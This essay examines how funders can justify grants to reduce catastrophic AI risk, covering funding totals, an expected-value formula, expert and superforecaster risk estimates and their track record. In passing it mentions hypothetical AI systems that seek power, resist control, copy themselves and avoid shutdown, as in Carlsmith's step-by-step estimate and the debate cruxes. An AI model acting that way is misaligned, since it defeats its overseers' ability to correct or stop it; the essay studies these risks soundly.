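# Funding work to reduce catastrophic AI risk: what evidence and forecasts can justify it

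## The funding decision and the quantities it depends on

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe in several ways. Someone might use an AI system to design a pathogen or to break into the networks that run power and water, or the operators of a very capable system might lose control of it. A global catastrophe is an event that kills or gravely harms a large share of humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. AI safety is research, engineering and policy work meant to make such events less likely. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field's funding to a small group of private donors and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The donors now include the largest charity in the United States, and they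 face the same problem as the first donors, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen.

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. If the institute fully succeeds, good mathematicians will change fields and prove something useful about how AI systems behave, and a laboratory will use the result to keep control of its next model, which would otherwise have escaped. People would then see no disaster, but they would also see none if no disaster had been coming or if somebody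 else had prevented it. The funder therefore has to decide on estimates, and will probably never learn whether they were right.

### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure, although its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It also committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. These figures are commitments, and the cash follows more slowly. More than $70 million for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they resist,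 will last two years, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will last three. The letter gives lower AI figures, $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, because they cover only the technical AI safety team.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is far richer. It had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, almost all of them a stake in OpenAI, and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation gave about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley. The most recent figure, from December 2026,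 is $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months, with several hundred million dollars already paid out, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Most of that $1 billion probably has little to do with catastrophic risk. The foundation announced $100 million for Alzheimer's research in April and $250 million for work on AI's economic effects in June (Sources, *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*). It followed with more than $125 million for health datasets in September (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 community nonprofits in October (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). These four sums total at least $525 million, so if all of them belong to the $1 billion, less than half of it remains for everything else. The programme closest to catastrophic risk is called AI resilience. In June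 its head, Wojciech Zaremba, put the grants then close to completion at more than $130 million (*Resilience in the age of AI*). That figure covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, so the part that bears on a global catastrophe is smaller. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion to AI resilience and health together, over an unstated number of years.

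Other donors work through intermediaries. Longview Philanthropy advises them and runs pooled funds; Founders Pledge collects pledges from entrepreneurs to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies; the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Adding these organisations' totals together counts some dollars twice, because one organisation often advises the donors whose gifts another reports. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at about $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient Giving's own $168 million would be between a fifth and two fifths. The two figures may not cover the same work, since the $168 million may exclude grants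 for AI policy, for example.

Governments also fund this work, sometimes through the same fund as companies. The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, had more than £27 million ($34 million) by February 2026, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Its projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so the mathematicians' institute is getting about eight times the fund's usual maximum.

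*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. The projection covers giving to all causes and is based on a model, not donors' pledges.

### The decision as a formula

The value of the $10 million grant depends on five quantities, and one can write it as their product:

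E = p × r × c × T × V

- E is the expected value of the grant, the good it does on average over all the ways things might turn out.
- p is the probability of the catastrophe in any one year if the work that the grant pays for never takes place.
- r is the share of that probability which the work removes.
- c is the counterfactual share, the part of the reduction that would not have come about without this grant.
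- T is persistence, the number of years for which the reduction lasts before something reverses it, overtakes it or makes it unnecessary.
- V is the value at stake, whatever the world loses if the catastrophe occurs. A funder may measure it in lives, in dollars or in some wider unit that includes future generations.

The formula is a simplification that treats the risk as small and steady from year to year. If the risk is concentrated in the few years when very capable systems first appear, only those years count towards T. An institute that needs six years to produce its first useful theorem would not help prevent a catastrophe in year four.

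The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from Coefficient Giving. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The institute's work removes one thousandth of that risk for ten years, and there is a 50% chance that another donor would have paid for all of it, so c is 0.5. The grant then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 10, which is 0.000005, or one chance in 200,000. Multiplying this by 800 million lives gives 4,000 expected deaths avoided, at $2,500 each.

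Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The grant has a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving 800 million people and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 4,000 lives, although no possible outcome saves 4,000 people. A funder who accepts this figure as a reason to pay has accepted that a grant can be worth making even if it will almost certainly save nobody.

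Changes in probability this small are awkward to write as percentages, so people who work on the subject use basis points, each equal to 0.01 percentage points. The imaginary grant removes a twentieth of a basis point of risk, which makes the cost $200 million per basis point. Basis points measure the absolute reduction in risk. If two people agree that a project removes a hundredth of the total risk, but one puts that total at 10% and the other at 1%, the first will credit the project with ten basis points and the second with one.

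Because the factors are multiplied together, errors in them multiply too. No one could tell by inspecting the proposal that the institute wouldn't remove a millionth of the risk instead of a thousandth, which would raise the cost per expected life saved from $2,500 to $2.5 million. American government agencies would still approve the grant, since they will spend about $10 million per expected death avoided, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life. A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $5,000 would refuse. The lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant is its funding bar, and these two bars differ by a factor of 2,000.

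The factors also depend on one another, so multiplying a best guess for each is a mistake. For example, there might be even odds between two worlds. In the first, AI systems are very hard to control, the risk is 2% a year, and the institute removes 0.01% of it. In the second, they are easier to control, the risk is 0.2% a year, and the institute removes 0.1% of it. The institute lowers the annual risk by 0.000002 in both worlds. Yet multiplying the average risk (1.1%) by the average share removed (0.055%) gives about three times as much, because it ignores the fact that the institute removes a smaller share of the risk when the risk is higher.

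The value of r can also be negative, and a funder who assumes it can't be will overestimate every grant. Campos and Schiff describe a persistent tension in the field between making AI safe and helping to build it. By their account, Yudkowsky, who was already warning of extinction, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, his institute's lead donor. Thiel became the first investor in the company, whose stated mission was to develop artificial general intelligence. It is still hard to say whether that introduction raised or lowered the risk.

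### What the next dollar does

Marginal cost-effectiveness is the good done by the next dollar, and it can be far below the average. Suppose the first $100 million in a field removes ten basis points of risk and the second $100 million removes one. The average is 5.5 basis points per $100 million, but a third $100 million will probably remove less than one.

Berger writes in his letter that Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, moving money between its funds until an extra dollar does as much good in one as in another. He adds that many of its best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the bar. Somebody first had to recruit a founder or all but create the organisation, and once it existed the decision to fund it was easy. In such cases the scarce input is the grantmaker's time, which the $10 million grant figure does not include, and Coefficient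 Giving now names staff time as its main constraint.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. If another foundation would have paid for the institute a month later, the $10 million funded it one month sooner and freed the other foundation's money for something else. A grant can also bring in money from other donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source, so a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, to give about a dollar more. Both donors can then truthfully say that their dollar was necessary for the whole project, but if each claims the whole result, the same good is counted twice.

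Partly for this reason, Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Other reasons are that some promising groups fall outside what Good Ventures will support, and that conservative or European policy groups benefit from having conservative or European donors. These reasons are plausible, but the 2–5 times figure is Coefficient Giving's own judgement, made while it was recruiting those donors and without a published calculation. The figure also uses a marginal grant from before the budget roughly tripled as its baseline.

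### Scoring the forecasters

The probability p has to come from somebody's judgement, and the obvious way to test that judgement is to check the person's past forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. The Brier score measures accuracy by taking the squared difference between each forecast and its outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) and averaging over all the questions. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

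A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If half the events in a set happen, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Another forecaster, who says either 90% or 10% and is right nine times in ten, is just as well calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.09 instead of 0.25, where lower is better.

The Brier score is poor at distinguishing between forecasts of rare events. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, and the difference is negligible once averaged with the ordinary questions in a forecaster's record. In the formula, however, the grant is worth ten times as much under the first forecast as under the second. A good record on elections and inflation is some reason to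 listen to a forecaster about catastrophe, but a funder cannot use it to choose between two small probabilities.

### Why a trial cannot settle it

Campos and Schiff note that foundations and government agencies increasingly require cost-effectiveness analysis, randomised controlled trials or high-quality studies that approximate them. In a randomised trial, researchers give a treatment to randomly chosen members of a large group and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. A trial of a malaria vaccine, for example, can count cases in both groups. AI catastrophe can't be studied this way, because there is only one Earth, the outcome may be years away, and nobody would allow a catastrophe to happen in an untreated group. With the invented numbers above, the grant lowers the ten-year risk from 1% to 0.9995%. Even if more Earths were available, a trial would need about six billion of them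 in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Trials can still test individual steps between funding and lower risk. A training programme with more good applicants than places could admit some of them at random and check five years later who works in AI safety. A laboratory can try a safety method on some copies of a model and not on others. But no trial can test the last step, from safer models or more researchers to a lower chance of disaster. Campos and Schiff write that some of the harms that concern the field may appear only in the future, which limits useful feedback about what works. The successes that Coefficient Giving lists are therefore intermediate, such as a cybersecurity test now used before new models are released, or more than 4,500 people trained through online courses.

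So funders instead combine several kinds of evidence, each of which bears on only some of the factors.

| Factor | Evidence that stands in for a trial | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| p, yearly probability | Estimates by experts and forecasters, their past accuracy, tests of AI systems, real incidents | The event has never happened, so nobody can score the estimates directly |
| r, share removed | Estimates for particular grants or kinds of work, laboratory tests of safety methods | The step from a useful result to a lower risk rests on judgement |
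| c, counterfactual share | Grantmakers' predictions, reviews of past grants, comparison with people or projects that went without | Nobody sees the world in which the funder said no |
| T, persistence | The survival of past laws, institutions, research and careers | AI may change faster than the fields that supply the data |
| V, value at stake | Economic models, the value of a statistical life, models of the long-run future | The answer turns on ethics, and on the background risk that some other catastrophe ends the benefit anyway |

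Strong evidence in one row does not make up for weak evidence in another. Incidents in which AI agents break into other people's computers may persuade a funder that p has risen, which is a reason to look harder for good projects. But the funder cannot tell from those incidents whether an institute for mathematicians would remove a thousandth of the risk, a millionth or none.

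## Expert and forecaster estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The question included no deadline, so a funder can't convert the 5% into p, the yearly probability of catastrophe.

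AI Impacts also asked about the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power, using different wordings for different respondents. The median answer was 5% when the question covered AI advances in general, and 10% when it covered only disasters that happen because humans cannot control advanced AI. These medians are incompatible, because the second kind of disaster is a subset of the first and cannot be more likely. A funder should therefore trust either figure only to within a factor of about two.

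Only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2022 survey replied. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the median estimate is too high. The 2023 answers also predate the models released in the past three years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of catastrophic risk. A survey respondent spends a few minutes on the question and gains nothing by being right, but tournament participants worked in teams through four stages, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

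The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for AI as the cause:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
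| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

People often confuse estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe with the higher estimates for all causes combined. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. The median expert gave 20% and 6%.

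If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 2.13% is about 0.03% a year and the AI experts' 12% is about 0.16%. The hypothetical grant to the mathematicians' institute cost $2,500 per expected death avoided, assuming a risk of 0.1% a year. The cost rises to about $9,000 with the superforecasters' figure and falls to about $1,500 with the experts'. A donor who can save a life elsewhere for $5,000 would therefore make the grant if they used the experts' forecast, but not if they used the superforecasters'. Spreading the risk evenly is a simplification, because the experts' medians imply that the yearly risk is highest, at roughly 0.23%, between 2030 and 2050. On their view, work that takes effect after 2050 would miss the most dangerous period.

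Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded the participants who best predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. People who were good at this gave lower estimates of the risk. The best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, against 12% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts together. The score may partly measure how well someone knows the other participants. Ordinary accuracy doesn't favor either group, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did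 about equally well on 38 short-range questions.

The two groups disagreed much less about how to allocate money. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among catastrophic risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. It also asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. In the post-tournament survey, superforecasters gave the largest share of this sum to nuclear weapons and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI was underfunded at the margin, even though they considered nuclear war almost twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

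### Framing, selection and missing base rates

The institute also asked the public for the chance of human extinction, and the median was 5% when people answered with a percentage but 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar probabilities, so the change in format may not explain the whole gap. In the discussion under the announcement, an employee of the institute argued that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandth of the effect on the public would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters. The participants' background reading also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%.

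Recruitment affected the results too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement treats AI risk as one of its main causes. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the estimates. People may have joined the movement because they had studied AI and found it dangerous, or they may think AI is dangerous because their friends in the movement do. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the small share of participants he dealt with.

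A forecaster normally starts with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander observes that the experts and forecasters gave similar answers where the past was a guide, for example on how much the climate will warm or how often the World Health Organization will declare an emergency. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Perhaps no event in recorded history meets the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity by Alexander's figures, but it took decades, which is probably too long to qualify.

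An AI catastrophe has no base rate, so people borrow one from something similar, and their estimates depend heavily on the comparison they choose. Some superforecasters thought of the internet, which raised economic growth less than its enthusiasts had predicted, and concluded that people who expect the most from a new technology are usually wrong. Many of the people most worried about AI think of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons rest on real history, and nobody has a good way to show which one fits AI.

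### Why debate changed so few minds

Four months of argument hardly changed either group's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as ideal reasoners do. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when any embarrassment over being wrong is far off. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long range, and overestimated how high other people's would be. This pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger begins after 2030.

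McCluskey's more practical complaint was that the organisers wanted people to attend to at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions, when he would rather have spent the time on the two or three that mattered most. In the spring of 2023, the institute tried something like what he wanted, with a much smaller group. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) describes the exercise as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

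The Forecasting Research Institute chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued online and talked on video calls about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that drop, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

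The sceptics and the worried group disagreed mainly about what would follow from AI progress. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and they expected similar progress by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, that it would be hard for an AI to kill everyone, and that long chains of theoretical argument are a poor guide to the future. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI, which included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery, at 30%, and the worried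 group put it at 40%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Funders who hope a few more years of evidence will settle the argument can therefore expect little from any single test. The sceptics' highest-ranked cruxes concerned lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, while the worried group's concerned progress in alignment research, so a discovery that persuades one side may not persuade the other.

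The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. It would not count AI systems taking permanent control of a rich world and leaving a few billion people alive, although humanity would have lost most of its future prospects. The institute also picked participants because they disagreed, and found the worried ones through Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community, so the two medians show how far apart informed people can be, not how opinion is distributed. Several sceptics still regarded their own numbers as alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

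### Multiplying the steps

A person who says "5%" in answer to a direct question gives a critic nothing to examine. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead split the claim into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. His subject was AI systems that can plan, understand their own strategic position and outperform humans at important tasks, and his deadline was 2070. Hadshar lists the first four steps:

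1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use then seek power with very serious effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

These probabilities multiply to about 14%. The last two steps are that the systems go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%) and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%). Including them brings the product to about 5%.

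The method shows where two people disagree. Someone who accepts every estimate except the third, and puts that step at 10%, gets a final probability of 1.3%, and the two can then discuss how hard it is to build safe systems. The method also helps a funder see which step a grant would affect. The mathematicians' institute would work mostly on the third step and could not affect the second.

But splitting a claim into steps can make the estimate too low, a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is failing to treat the earlier steps as evidence about the later ones. Suppose a claim has three steps, and the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with an 80% chance of each step, or safe, with a 20% chance of each. A forecaster who ignores the connection between steps gives each one 50% and gets 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 51.2% and 0.8%, or 26%, because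 if the first step happens, the world is probably the dangerous one, and the later steps are more likely. Another cause is reluctance to call any step nearly certain. Six steps at a cautious 90% each give only 53%. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also overstate the risk. A forecaster who knows little and assigns about 50% to each of six steps will get about 1.6%, however small the real risk is. If the claim depends on a seventh step that nobody listed, the product is too high.

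Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, which also notes that reviewers who used the same steps reached different probabilities. Raising the first five steps to 75%, 90%, 45%, 75% and 45% changes none of them by more than ten points, but it raises the product from 5% to almost 10%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step's probability is 65% or 75%, so the list is more useful for locating a disagreement than for estimating the size of the risk.

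### Writing the scenarios first

Carlsmith's chain describes one broad way AI could cause a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more basic difficulty is that nobody can list all the possible AI disasters, so nobody estimates the probability of the ones they haven't imagined. Its proposed remedy comes from terrorism insurance. An American programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, and specifies the street corner in Atlanta, the 100 pounds of TNT and the wind direction for one of them.

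In their proposal, one team writes a scenario in similar detail, and a separate group with underwriting experience estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency adds the results to a running estimate of total risk, publishes the estimate and orders another scenario. In one of their examples, a terrorist asks an AI system for a cheap nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars. The simplest form of the calculation is the one insurers use, in which the expected yearly loss is the number of events expected per year multiplied by the average loss per event. To use invented figures, a disaster expected once in 200 years that costs $500 billion adds $2.5 billion to the expected yearly loss.

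Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to work independently of the scenario writers so that the writers' enthusiasm for a story does not affect the probability estimate. They expect the detail to restrain pessimists as well, since an underwriter has to give an implausible plot a low probability. This may be optimistic, because each added detail often makes a story more convincing even though it makes it less likely, and underwriters have no claims history for AI catastrophes against which to check their estimates. The insurance exercise that Carpenter and colleagues cite covered only losses, not probability.

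In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also want to combine scenarios with numbers, drawing on methods from nuclear power and aviation. They criticize AI companies for mostly measuring what a model can do, when the risk also depends on who would use a dangerous ability, against whom, and what defences exist. They emphasize dependence between steps. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together 1% of the time, but if the same flaw defeats both, they fail together 10% of the time. Engineers can show such connections in a branching diagram but not in a single chain of percentages. The probabilities on the branches still come from expert judgement wherever data are missing, so the method reduces errors in reasoning more than errors caused by a lack of knowledge.

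### Turning many estimates into one

The funder's formula uses a single probability, p, so the estimates have to be combined, and the way of combining them can matter more than who gave them. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 12.3% and their median is 1%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 2.2%. It converts each probability into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the fifth root of their product, and converts the result back into a probability.

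| Estimates | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 12.3% | 2.2% | 1% |
| The same without the 50% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.75% |
| The same five, with 0.0001% in place of 0.1% | 12.3% | 0.6% | 1% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate, and the geometric mean is sensitive to very low ones. The median is robust to both, which is convenient for reporting a tournament, but it would still be 1% if the two highest forecasters had said 90% and 99%. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction by 2030 ran from zero to 21.9%. A single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, regardless of the other estimates. With 88 forecasters, the 21.9% estimate alone would lift the mean to at least 0.25%, about 2,500 times the group's final median.

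The mean is the best single estimate for a funder who wants to maximize expected value. If each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right, the grant is worth a great deal under one forecast and little under the others, and averaging its value over all five gives the same answer as using 12.3%. Using the median would undervalue the grant twelvefold. Valuing the grant separately under each forecast and then averaging is better still, because the share of the risk it removes may vary with the level of risk.

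The case for the geometric mean rests on a different assumption, that the forecasters share the same evidence and their answers are noisy estimates of one quantity. The geometric mean also responds more consistently to new evidence. If all five forecasters learn something that doubles their odds, the geometric mean of their odds doubles too. The mean of their probabilities rises to only 17.6%, whereas doubling the odds of the old mean would give 21.9%.

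The dispute is about how much weight to give the forecaster who says 50%. A funder can use a weighted mean, and one who trusts that forecaster half as much as each of the others should use 8.1%. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the result then depends on whom the panel's organiser invites. The final medians from the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, give a mean of 10.1% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.7%. Even with no new evidence about AI, the mean across participants would have been closer to 7% if the institute had recruited twice as many sceptics with the same views.

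## How accurate forecasts about AI and the distant future have been

A funder could weight the members of a panel by how often they have been right. Many of the people who gave a probability of catastrophe by 2100 also predicted smaller events whose outcomes are now known. If the most accurate of them agreed about the danger, the funder could use their figure for p and ignore everyone else's.

### The tournament's first results

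By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, and superforecasters and experts had scored about equally well on them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored far worse, at about the level of the tournament's third percentile.

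Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests how well a system understands long passages. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
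|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts about AI may have been more accurate than the superforecasters' simply because people who work on a technology expect a lot from it, and AI happened to advance quickly. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where they were further from the truth than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

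Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though even the median did not beat extending the trend. That improvement was far larger than the gap between the groups, so for ordinary questions, asking many people matters more than choosing which group to ask.

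To check whether accurate forecasters held different views about the long run, the institute then divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, participants who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts had given lower estimates of AI risk.

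### Benchmarks and other measures of AI progress

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on benchmarks before. From 2021 to 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of progress on tests such as MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind missed by the widest margins. Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a website that pools its members' predictions, were the best calibrated. After a year of feedback, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still guessing too low.

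A larger exercise found errors in both directions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress, with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that error.

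Prieto has doubts about one reading of these results, that AI systems improve quickly on tests while money and attention follow more slowly. The computing questions relied partly on a list of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after.

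The Metaculus crowd only narrowly beat chance. It averaged 0.70 on a scale where spreading probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, while the site's average for questions of this kind was 2.17. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas with well-calibrated forecasts the second result would be four times as common. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts did better in an earlier, smaller contest, averaging 1.77 on comparable questions and showing no bias towards fast or slow progress. That is some evidence against the idea that people who worry about AI exaggerate its progress, though only 34 of the questions had resolved.

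The Forecasting Research Institute collects monthly forecasts about AI from scientists, economists, people in the industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, as a way to map what each group believes and why. One of the panel's early forecasts again underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

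A reader commented that the test set contained only 15 problems. The experts' 2026 forecast of 14% meant solving about two of them, and GPT-5.2 had solved five, so the forecast was off by about three problems. Several earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. The 2030 forecast is harder to excuse, because a model almost immediately reached a score that the median expert had expected to take five years.

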